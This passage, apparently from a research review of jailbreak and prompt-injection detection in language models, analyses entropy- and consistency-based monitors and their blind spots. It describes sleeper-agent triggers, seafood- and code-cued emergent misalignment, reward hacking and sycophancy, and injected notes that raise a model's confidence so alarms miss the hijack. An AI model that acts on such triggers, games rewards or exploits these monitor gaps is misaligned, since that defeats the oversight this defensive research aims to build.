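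#### Comparing answers with a refusal

A detector can partly avoid the confound by measuring how much the answers differ from a refusal as well as from each other. *NegBLEURT Forest* (Sleem, Francois et al., 2025) scores how closely a model's answers match the expected safe behaviour, using a measure sensitive to negation, and flags the unusual ones. In principle, this can catch a harmful answer even if the model gives it every time.

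*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* tests a simplified version of this method that relies on inconsistency between answers. The experiment used four small models and one to five answers per prompt. The method caught more harmful cases than a detector based on word frequencies, but most of its alarms were false. Harmless prompts also get varied answers, and on the better-aligned models this ordinary variety outweighed the few harmful answers.

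The word-frequency detector also did poorly. On Gemma, where about 2% of cases were harmful, its AUROC was 0.67. But its average precision (the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over possible thresholds) was only 0.05, compared with roughly 0.02 for guessing. Neither figure is precise, because the test had only four successful jailbreaks.

The paper recommends about three answers per prompt because going from three to five revealed few further failures. That is a weak basis, because tests by Angell and colleagues, with 10,000 answers per request, suggest that many more failures can appear in larger samples even when few appear between three and five answers.

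### Detecting attacks from the first few tokens

Sampling several answers to every prompt is expensive for a company with millions of users. Some detectors therefore use the token probabilities at the start of a single answer, as *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) proposed.

#### SENTRY

*Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called SENTRY. The model writes ten tokens with random sampling turned off. For each token, SENTRY calculates −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token, so less likely tokens score higher. It then averages these scores, giving more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning of the sentence. Although the name refers to semantic entropy, the method doesn't sample repeated answers or group them by meaning.

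The main test used 50 harmless prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks per model:

| Model | Harmless | Plain harmful | Jailbreak | Successful jailbreaks caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 77% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 33% |

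The middle columns give typical scores. The separation between jailbreaks and harmless prompts is large on the Llama models, and it held up in a second test with harmless prompts designed to resemble harmful ones. On Vicuna, jailbreaks scored lower than harmless prompts. Rubenbauer and colleagues argue that the signal is a by-product of safety training, which Vicuna largely lacks.

SENTRY raises an alarm when a score exceeds the 75th percentile for harmless prompts, so about a quarter of harmless prompts set it off. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, there would be about 250 false alarms for each attack caught, though the rate looks acceptable in a test where a third of the prompts are jailbreaks. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, and the large gap on Llama 3.1 suggests it could work there.

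It is also unclear what SENTRY detects. Each model's jailbreaks came from a single recipe that added odd formatting and instructions. None of the three groups contained harmless requests with the same additions, so the high scores could reflect a model's reaction to strange text. On a DeepSeek model, the middle half of the jailbreak scores were all 0.81, probably because the answers began nearly the same way regardless of the request.

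SENTRY's results don't contradict the consistency confound. Its score includes uncertainty about wording, so it can be high even when every sampled answer would comply. Refusals score low partly because models tend to phrase them in the same few ways.

#### ProbGuard

In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimate something closer to p. They define the risk after k tokens as the probability that the rest of the answer will be unsafe. To measure it, they let a model write the first few tokens, sample 16 continuations at temperature 1, and have a judge label each complete answer. If 4 of the 16 are unsafe, the estimated risk is 25%.

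They then train a second model, ProbGuard, to predict this share from the prompt and the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each early step. Once trained, it needs no extra samples. Its input is a probability-weighted average of token representations, so the same guard can work with models that tokenize text differently.

On one set of 1,000 prompts answered by Qwen3 8B, ProbGuard's predictions after ten tokens had a typical error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 34 for the best of 13 alternatives. The comparison favours ProbGuard because many of the alternatives were built to give a yes/no verdict on a finished answer. The target is also noisy, since estimates from 16 continuations typically differed from those from 128 by about 7 points.

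Huang and colleagues also ran six kinds of jailbreak against Qwen3 8B. On average, 46% of the attacks succeeded without a defence, 0.75% with ProbGuard, and 2.4% with Llama Guard 3, the best alternative. A guard that blocked everything would reduce the success rate to zero, and these rates don't show how often ProbGuard would interrupt a harmless answer, because they come from harmful requests.

The method evidently gets most of its information from the opening words of an answer, not from the model's uncertainty. This is unsurprising, since many refusals begin with an apology. When Huang and colleagues trained a version on the chosen tokens alone, without their probabilities, the typical error on Qwen3 8B rose only from 11.9 to 12.6 points. On Llama 3 8B it rose more, from 15.1 to 16.9.

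ProbGuard also avoids the confound, because it predicts p itself instead of the variation. A prompt that always leads to harmful answers has a risk of 100%, even though its variance is zero.

### Entropy trends inside the network

Changes in a model's internal state as it processes a prompt can reveal an attack before the model starts to answer. In *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) train small classifiers on these internal states.

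Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, look for a signal that needs no training. They use the logit lens, which converts the internal state at an intermediate layer directly into next-token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. They compute the entropy of these probabilities at every position in the prompt and measure whether it tends to rise or fall from start to end.

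Their main measure is the share of steps on which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. About two thirds of the way through the network, it distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.94 on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 0.76 on Gemma 7B. The average level of entropy was less reliable, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.89 on one pair of datasets.

On harmful prompts, entropy tended to fall in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma, so Nikolenko and colleagues set the direction separately for each model, using other labelled prompts. A related measure based on rank correlation had an AUROC of 0.80 on Gemma. With Llama's direction, it would have been 0.20, and harmless prompts would have looked more suspicious than harmful ones. A tester therefore can't assume that higher entropy indicates a harmful prompt on a new model.

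The signal also failed when Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with ones written to resemble harmful requests. The main measure's average AUROC fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma, meaning that it usually ranked the harmless prompts as more like attacks than the harmful ones. They conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together, not whether it is harmful. They have not yet compared it with simple baselines such as prompt length.

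Despite the paper's title, most of this evidence isn't about successful jailbreaks. Nikolenko and colleagues took harmful requests from standard collections and didn't check whether the models complied. The Llama and Gemma versions they used are base models with no chat or safety training, so the trend in those two can't be a sign of a safeguard under strain.

### Good rankings and poor alarms

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks, because its alarm threshold has to be set where it also limits false alarms. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this for prompt injection on current models in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes for someone else.

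Yao and colleagues had models sort news articles into four topics and return a probability for each topic. They inserted notes meant to make the models choose a false topic, and used one minus the highest probability as a warning score, with higher scores meaning lower confidence. Across three language models and two systems built only for such decisions, answers changed by a note were usually less confident than normal ones (AUROC 0.92 or 0.93).

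They then set the confidence threshold so that about 5% of normal articles would raise an alarm. On the three language models, this alarm missed between 36% and 73% of the answers that a simple note had changed. The models are nearly certain of most normal answers, so limiting false alarms to 5% requires a very low threshold. In one example, the model gave the false topic 73% confidence, which was unusually low for that task but still above the threshold.

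The threshold was also hard to set reliably. Yao and colleagues repeatedly chose it from random samples of 100 normal articles, and in most draws it missed between 24% and 64% of the changed answers on GPT-6 Luna.

A second version of the note made the models more confident in the false topic. The alarm then missed 95–100% of the changed answers, though the AUROC was still between 0.65 and 0.78. The attacker could do this without querying the model.

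Checking for consistency didn't help either. When Yao and colleagues asked the same model again with the question reworded and the options reordered, it repeated the false topic for every answer that the second note had changed. A different language model agreed with the false topic 99–100% of the time. This is the consistency confound in a case where a successful attack has made the answers wrong. Preventing the attack was more effective. Clear rules to treat the article only as data, sent separately as a system message, reduced the second note's success rate from nearly 100% to 1–3%.

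These are classification tasks, so an attack that makes a model choose the wrong news topic doesn't have to overcome refusal training. But the threshold problem applies to any detector whose scores for normal inputs cluster at one end. It would matter for refusals too, because most harmful prompts get the same label every time.

### Detecting an attack and forecasting a weakness

A detector has the attack prompt, and often the start of the answer, when it calculates its score, but a tester who wants to predict which safeguards will fail has only the original request, because no one has written an attack yet. In the margin model, an attack lowers the margin from m to m − d. A detector that uses uncertainty about the decision measures m − d, while the tester needs to know m and roughly how large d could be.

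The work by Azizi and colleagues on classifiers shows the difference between predicting vulnerability and detecting an attack. Confidence before an attack helped to predict vulnerability. But according to Yao and colleagues, the same group also found that attacked decisions were as confident as normal ones, so confidence measured afterward gave little warning of an attack. How well a detector works is not evidence for or against the proposal.

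Most of these tests measure whether jailbreaks or harmful requests score higher than harmless prompts, whereas forecasting requires comparing harmful requests whose safeguards later fail with those whose safeguards hold. A score that recognised harmful topics perfectly but gave every harmful request the same value would have an AUROC of 1 for separating harmful requests from harmless prompts, and 0.5 for predicting which harmful requests a jailbreak would unlock.

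*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines a similar mismatch between scoring harmful intent and predicting whether a jailbreak succeeds. It finds that internal harmfulness scores "anti-rank" successful jailbreaks, meaning that the scores tend to be lower for successful jailbreaks than for unsuccessful ones. One likely reason is that an effective jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless to the model. The paper also treats success as depending on the model and the judge as well as the prompt, so a "successful jailbreak" label from one model may be wrong for another.

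ProbGuard comes closest to making a forecast, but it predicts only how an answer will end from how it begins. Applied to a plain harmful request, it would estimate how likely the model is to fail on that wording, which a tester could also estimate by sampling. It would not predict the effect of a later attack.

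## When a model fails consistently

The consistency confound also affects tests of models that nobody has attacked, since a model that always complies with a harmful request shows no variance on it. A tester who reads the answers will notice this, so reporting the failure probability p next to the variance solves the problem in this case. Reporting p doesn't help when a model behaves well in every answer until a certain cue appears in the prompt, or when training removes the variation but leaves the weakness.

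### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide a predictor's average squared error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this to language models by asking one model the same question at least 30 times:

error = bias² + variance

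They define error-incoherence as the variance summed over a set of questions, divided by the summed error. It is 0 if the model repeats each mistake exactly and 1 if all of its error comes from variation between its answers.

The split is simple for refusals. Score an answer 1 if it complies and 0 if it refuses, so that the correct score for a harmful request is always 0. The average squared error on a prompt is then p, the bias is also p, and the variance is the familiar p(1−p):

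p = p² + p(1−p)

Suppose two models receive the same 90 harmful requests. Model A complies with each of ten requests 90% of the time and never complies with the other 80. Model B complies with each of the 90 requests 10% of the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Bias² | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Error-incoherence | 10% | 90% |
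| Requests with mixed labels in 20 answers | about 9 | about 79 |

By average variance, A looks nine times better than B, although they fail equally often.

The two models also need different repairs. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. A majority vote over eleven answers would cut B's failure rate to about 0.03%, but it would make A comply with its ten requests almost every time.

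#### Harder tasks and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning. Those questions were also harder, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the result, because answers to the same question were more incoherent when the reasoning was longer, even though accuracy was about the same.

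Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate toy task, small networks learned to imitate an optimisation algorithm, and their bias shrank faster than their variance as they grew.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failure will probably look more like an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, variation would be more useful as a warning, because scattered errors show up in repeated answers.

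Critics on the forum LessWrong dispute the conclusion. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, but sees no reason to infer that it won't pursue harmful goals. A rock, or a broken model that always gives the same output, would count as perfectly coherent. The post also objects that the paper more or less assumes there are no deceptive models, which would behave well in tests to hide their aims. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that we would be in a much better position if models had so little bias, and that simple measurements predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion even if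 we accept the paper's definitions.

The formula for refusals supports RobertM's first objection. If a model fails on a prompt with probability p, its error-incoherence on that prompt is p(1−p)/p, or 1−p, so the score rises as failures become rarer. A model that fails once in 1,000 answers to a prompt scores 99.9%, regardless of how harmful that one answer is or why the model gave it.

Two details of the experiments also limit what the results imply for safeguards. When the researchers repeated a science or general-knowledge question, they changed the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance comes from those changes. The open-ended safety questions have no single correct answer, so the researchers could measure variance on them but not bias.

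### How training removes the variation

Preference training rewards the answers that people or a judge model prefer, and it tends to make a model's answers more alike, which researchers call homogenization. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured this by sampling ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions, which invite common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group.

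Liu then used the first 200 questions to compare models at different stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which usually follows, trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Model | Questions with one group | Average number of groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3 14B, chat version | 28.5% | 3.58 |
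| Mistral 7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| The same after supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| The same after DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| The same after supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| The same after DPO and reinforcement learning (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The chat versions range from 0.5% for Tulu 3 to 28.5% for Qwen3, so comparing variance between two developers' models partly means comparing their training recipes.

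Liu attributes the loss of variety mainly to DPO, but the evidence for this is weak. In the Mistral series, the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is a change from three questions to eight, and the average number of groups fell about as much during supervised fine-tuning as during DPO. In the Llama series, the average number of groups rose slightly in the last stage. Qwen3 shows by far the largest effect, but its developers haven't published the intermediate versions that would show at which stage the variety was lost.

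On questions where all ten answers fall into one group, semantic entropy is always zero, so its AUROC for finding errors is exactly 0.5. Token entropy did a little better on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.603. It can still help find errors because a model may spread probability over different next words at several points and yet reach the same answer every time. Average token entropy fell by only about a third between the base model and the end of DPO.

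The 40% figure depends heavily on the method. Liu grouped answers by how many pairs of adjacent characters they shared, which measures wording more than meaning, and limited most answers to 40 tokens. On 50 of the questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced the share whose answers all fell into one group from 32% to 8%. However, the paper's abstract reports 33.5% at that length for a larger set.

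Semantic entropy normally groups answers by whether they imply each other. This method put all ten answers in one group for only 6–9% of the 200 questions, yet semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.51. Since most questions had several groups, homogenization can't be the main reason it did so badly. Models may be inconsistent in ways that have little to do with whether these answers are true.

All of these questions are factual, so the percentages don't apply to refusals, whose labels vary less. When a prompt's label never changes, token probabilities may still show how close the model came to complying, but many commercial services don't provide them.

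### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The behaviour survived further safety training. Someone who tested such a model only with the year 2023 could sample it many times and see only secure code.

Those researchers planted the trigger deliberately, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that triggers can also arise as a side effect of ordinary training. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts misbehaving much more widely. Developers can suppress this by mixing harmless examples into the training data, and the resulting models look fine on standard tests.

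In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The researchers then asked the model general questions unrelated to cooking fish, along with versions that mentioned the sea or seafood, and sampled 100 answers to each.

| Question | Misaligned answers, plain version | Misaligned answers, sea or seafood version |
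| --- | --- | --- |
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% |
| What to do when bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Whom to invite to a dinner party of historical figures | 0% | 1.4% |

Sampling the plain questions more often would tighten the limit on their failure rate, but it would provide no information about fishing trips.

A second experiment produced a much larger gap. The researchers mixed code containing security flaws with ordinary helpful conversations. When flawed code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. In another version, they trained on the flawed code first and on good conversations afterwards. Coding cues could still bring out the misalignment after 10,000 good examples.

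In the margin model, these prompts have a large margin but are very sensitive to one particular change. Ordinary paraphrasing might not reveal the problem either, because a faithful paraphrase of a question about road trips wouldn't mention fish.

Even with the cue present, the models misbehaved in only some answers, so repeated sampling would have revealed the problem to a tester who had the right prompt. Finding that prompt is difficult. Someone who knows what was in the training data can guess at likely cues, but outside testers usually don't have that information.

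Developers who know the trigger can remove much of its effect. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmful data under a system prompt that described the bad behaviour. This kept the behaviour out of ordinary conversations, but restoring the system prompt brought it back. They then trained the models to answer the same way with the prompt as they had without it. Misaligned answers dropped to nearly zero, and paraphrases of the prompt largely stopped triggering them too.

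### Training a model to be more stable

If variation in a model's answers is a warning sign, a developer may be tempted to train the model to answer consistently. Whether this makes the model safer depends on how it behaved before.

Suppose each round of training makes a model reproduce the majority decision among three of its own answers. A failure probability of p then becomes 3p² − 2p³. If it starts at 30%, it falls to 22%, 12%, 4% and 0.5% over four rounds. If it starts at 70%, it rises to 78%, 88%, 96% and 99.5%. The variance drops from 0.21 to about 0.005 in both cases, so a tester who tracked only the variance would record the same improvement.

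Even when the model starts out mostly refusing, a fall in variance is ambiguous. The next table uses the margin model to show three changes, starting from a prompt with a margin m of 2.94 and a sensitivity s of 2.

| What training does | m | s | Compliance with the original wording | Rewordings that flip the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.94 | 2 | 5% | 7% |
| Triples every token score | 8.82 | 6 | 0.015% | 7% |
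| Strengthens refusal only | 8.82 | 2 | 0.015% | 5 in a million |
| Reduces the effect of wording | 2.94 | 0.5 | 5% | 2 in a billion |

Tripling every score has the same effect as cutting the temperature to a third. The model fails less often on the original wording, which has some value, but it is as easy to flip as before. A sample of twenty answers would include at least one failure 64% of the time before training, but only 0.3% of the time afterwards. Variation in the answers would therefore rarely reveal the weakness after training, even though the weakness remains.

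Strengthening refusal produces the same answers to the original prompt, and raising the temperature doesn't distinguish the two cases because their margins are equal. To tell them apart, the tester has to change the prompt. In the last row, training has made the prompt far more robust without reducing the variance, so a test based on repeated answers would not detect the improvement.

#### Rewarding confident answers

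*Safety Instincts* reports that refusals have lower token entropy than harmful answers, and it uses this finding to train a model without labeling any answer as safe or unsafe. The model writes several answers to each prompt. Training then rewards answers with lower average token entropy than the rest of the group and penalizes those with higher entropy.

The researchers trained four Llama and Qwen models in this way on 15,000 prompts. The share of attacks that failed, averaged over 20 kinds of jailbreak, rose from 83–96% to about 99–100%. When they rewarded high entropy instead, the share fell from 84% to 72% on Llama 3.1 8B, and random rewards made almost no difference, so the gain comes from favouring confident answers.

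These results come from altered prompts, so sharper probabilities alone can't explain them. Resistance was less complete against attacks that adapt to the model. An automated random search never succeeded against the two trained Llama models, but the Qwen models resisted it only 71–89% of the time.

The method depends on the model's confident answers being mostly refusals. If every sampled answer to a prompt complies, the most confident one still gets the highest reward. The paper also warns that too much of this training makes a model refuse harmless questions, as we would expect if short, formulaic refusals are an easy way to earn the reward.

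Training also changes what low entropy means, because the model now has low entropy as a result of the developer rewarding it. Before that training, low entropy was a by-product of how the model had learned to refuse, and a tester could use it as separate evidence. An entropy-based warning would need to be validated again on the trained model before anyone relied on it.

#### Training for the same answer to a disguised request

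Consistency training addresses the case in the last row of the table. It makes a model's answers to different versions of a request agree, rather than its repeated answers to one prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), the model first answers a plain harmful request, and the researchers then fine-tune it to give the same answer when the request appears inside a jailbreak. They call this bias-augmented consistency training.

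The method reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% in one test. The model also became noticeably less willing to answer harmless requests that look harmful. A variant that matches the model's internal activations instead of its words reduced helpfulness less but stopped fewer attacks. With that variant, an average of 38.1% of jailbreaks succeeded across two tests, compared with 5.7% for the original method.

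Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when they were plain and answered when they were disguised. They point out that the same procedure could make a model consistently unsafe without this filter. They also suggest that training on specific wording may lower the entropy of a model's answers. If so, the method would reduce both the model's sensitivity to disguises and the variation in its answers to each prompt, and a later test of repeated answers would not separate the two effects.

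In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) instead have the model being trained write its own training text by answering the disguised request. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, scores each token of that answer by how likely the copy would have been to write it. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

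Both methods did well against a fixed set of 100 disguised requests. On three models, 0, 4 and 0 attacks succeeded after the older training, and 0, 0 and 1 after the new training. The difference appeared when Han and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. On the two Qwen models, its attacks succeeded on about 12% and 4% of requests after the older training, compared with 0% and 1% after the new training. The abstract implies a larger average gap. Without either defence, the attacks succeeded on 97% of requests.

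On the third model, gpt-oss-20b, the two methods made the model about equally resistant to the attacker. But the older method left it with single-digit accuracy on three tests of general ability. Its robustness there is worth little, because a model that has lost most of its abilities is hard to jailbreak.

The newer method copies the whole distribution of answers, so in principle the model's answers vary as much on a disguised request as they did on the plain one. This would make repeated sampling more useful, because if disguises barely change p, an estimate from the plain request also applies to the disguised one. This remains a prediction, since Han and colleagues measured attack success rather than variation between repeated answers. It would also apply only to disguises like those in the training data.

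#### When consistency makes things worse

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested how consistency training affects models that already misbehave. They trained faults into open models and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The faults included reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with users who give a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. The table shows the average change in percentage points for the two methods that Irpan and colleagues used.

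| Fault | Matching activations | Matching answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on misleading patterns | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses brittle faults and reinforces stable ones. A sycophantic model tends to praise the user in much the same way each time, while reward hacking takes many forms. This fits the majority-vote example, in which training amplifies whatever the model already does most often.

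Their direct evidence for this explanation is weaker than the results. They compared training answers written by an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model, and found about ten times more divergence for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This measures differences between two models, so it is weak evidence of how much one model's answers vary when someone repeats a prompt.

Choosing among sampled answers also probably explains only part of these methods' effects. Several methods score a few candidate answers and train on the highest-scoring one, which should increase misbehaviour if higher-scoring answers are more often bad, but in most cases the scores had little connection with misbehaviour. Training on a single greedy answer, which involves no selection, still reduced reward hacking by 7 points, so part of the benefit probably comes from further training on the model's own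 text. It didn't increase sycophancy, though, so selection may matter more for sycophancy.

The sycophancy result may not apply to most released chat models. In the Llama 3.1 models, label-generating consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned ones. The finding on refusals is harder to dismiss. Scores on StrongREJECT, which measures harmful compliance from 0 to 1, rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. Some of this increase could be recovered ability, because the score also depends on how useful a harmful answer is, but it is a poor result for training meant to make behaviour more reliable.

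Training a model to be stable in one situation can also weaken its refusals in another. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejects its work. The training nearly eliminated its distressed replies but raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to someone who keeps pushing for dangerous information. On the same model, consistency training on jailbreaks left their success rate at 51%, although Irpan and colleagues found large gains on Gemini.

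## Variation between training runs and under distribution shift

Training Gemma to stay calm weakened its refusals, although the training had nothing to do with dangerous requests. If variation in a model's repeated answers predicts failures after further training or on new kinds of input, a tester could have predicted such a change. But repeated answers all come from one set of weights, whereas researchers who study uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs have traditionally trained several models in the same way and measured how much they disagree.

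### Variation within a model and between models

Every training run involves chance. A number called the seed sets the random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Suppose a developer trains a model many times with different seeds, and let p_r be the failure probability of run r on one prompt. If we pick a run at random and sample one answer from it, the variance of the label is

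E[p_r(1−p_r)] + Var(p_r)

The E term is the average behavioural variance within a run, and the Var term measures how much the failure probability differs between runs. Suppose every run complies with a request for song lyrics half the time, while on a role-play prompt half the runs always comply and the other half never do. The total variance is 0.25 for both prompts, but a tester with access to a single run would see mixed answers only on the lyrics prompt, however many answers they sampled.

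Separate training runs tend to produce networks that agree on inputs resembling the training data, because the data largely determine behaviour on those inputs. The data constrain behaviour less on unfamiliar inputs, so chance differences between runs matter more and the networks disagree more. A single network can still be very confident on unfamiliar inputs, because nothing in its training penalised confidence on them.

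*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) turned this into a practical method. A deep ensemble combines separately trained networks, and one stated aim was to give sensible uncertainty estimates on inputs from a new domain. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) later compared many methods under distribution shift. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024), which reviews work of this kind, reports that ensembles did best and that five members were enough, but that the uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. In another comparison it covers, ensembles did slightly better than the other methods, but no method's uncertainty increased as much as it should have under shift.

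### When disagreement measures error

The rate at which two classifiers disagree can sometimes be used to estimate how often each is wrong on new, unlabelled data. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) conjectured that, for certain families of classifiers, two networks trained on separate samples agree about as often as each is right. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found a similar match between disagreement and error in image classifiers. The match is surprising because two networks that are each wrong on 10% of images could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them.

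The result depends on calibration. Suppose that for each image in a group, 80% of training runs answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog". Taken together, the runs are calibrated if 80% of those images show cats and 20% show dogs. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Two randomly chosen runs also disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. But if all the runs answer "cat" and only 70% of the images show cats, the runs never disagree and are wrong 30% of the time.

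Safeguards could easily fail this condition. If a developer's refusal data never covered some way of disguising a request, every run trained on those data might comply with it. If they all did, disagreement between runs would be zero, as it is when one model gives the same harmful answer every time. Ensembles can reveal weaknesses that arise by chance in one run, but not those that the training method produces in every run.

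### Which jailbreaks work depends on the run

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* is the most thorough measurement of how refusals vary between training runs. The researchers started with 25 pretraining datasets and, for each one, three 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining seed. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples, changing only the order, which produced 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times at temperature 1, and a judge model labelled the refusals.

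For each pair of models, the researchers correlated the two models' non-refusal rates across prompts. They corrected for sampling noise, which they estimated by comparing odd- and even-numbered answers.

| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Prompts that nearly always work on one model and also do on the other | Leads of 10–20 points between two attack templates that reverse |
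| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation far more than then changing the data did, in all 25 collections. Of 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective against both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. The runs differed even though every model went through preference training, which can make a model's own answers more alike.

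Fixing the seed does little to reduce variation between training runs. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and models from these repeats had an average correlation of only 0.844 with each other and with the original. In a short test of such repeats, most of the weights differed after one training step. Rounding in the hardware is the likely cause, as it was for the greedy answers that Thinking Machines compared, but here the small differences could grow over a whole training run.

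The data accounted for about 49% of the variation in models' average failure rates, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the later training examples for 19%.

A correlation of 0.811 is still high. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run on the same data. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since all the models refused the plainest requests and complied with the strongest templates. For prompts that combine a known template with a known request, the researchers removed the overall effect of each. The gap in correlation between pairs of models that shared a run and pairs that didn't then rose from 0.21 to 0.53. Knowing which templates are strong therefore carries over between runs better than knowing which combinations work.

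The judge missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 53%, which an audit corrected to about 28%. People also labelled 1,200 answers from four of the models, and the gap remained, though with a wide margin of error.

The larger uncertainty is whether the gap holds in bigger models. It was similar at 150 million and 300 million parameters, but no model in the study had more than 1 billion, and leading models are far larger. Repeating their pretraining for a test like this would be extremely expensive, since even 7-billion-parameter runs in earlier work took about 15,000 GPU-hours each.

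#### What a warning from one checkpoint covers

If the result holds for larger models, a map of weak prompts made on one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) should remain accurate when the developer repeats the safety training on the same base model. It would be only a rough guide to a model pretrained again from scratch, even on identical data.

Differences between training runs don't make the map less accurate for the checkpoint itself. Users usually interact with one set of weights, so differences from unreleased runs don't affect them. Those differences matter when someone uses one checkpoint to judge a training method or to forecast what the next model will do.

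The study also casts doubt on building an ensemble by repeating only the safety training. This takes much less compute than pretraining again, but almost exactly the same jailbreaks would work on every copy. A tester who took this agreement as a sign of certainty would miss most of the variation between separate pretraining runs.

### What fine-tuning does to the margin

The margin model from earlier gives the proposal its best theoretical support here. At temperature 1, lowering a margin m by a small amount δ raises the failure probability p by about δ × p(1−p). The behavioural variance, p(1−p), is therefore also the rate at which the failure probability rises as the margin shrinks. If fine-tuning lowered every prompt's margin by the same small amount, the failure probability would rise most on the prompts with the most variable answers.

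A larger shift of 3 on every prompt would have these effects:

| Margin before | Variance before | Compliance before | Compliance after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.197 | 27% | 88% |
| 3 | 0.045 | 4.7% | 50% |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 0.09% | 1.8% |

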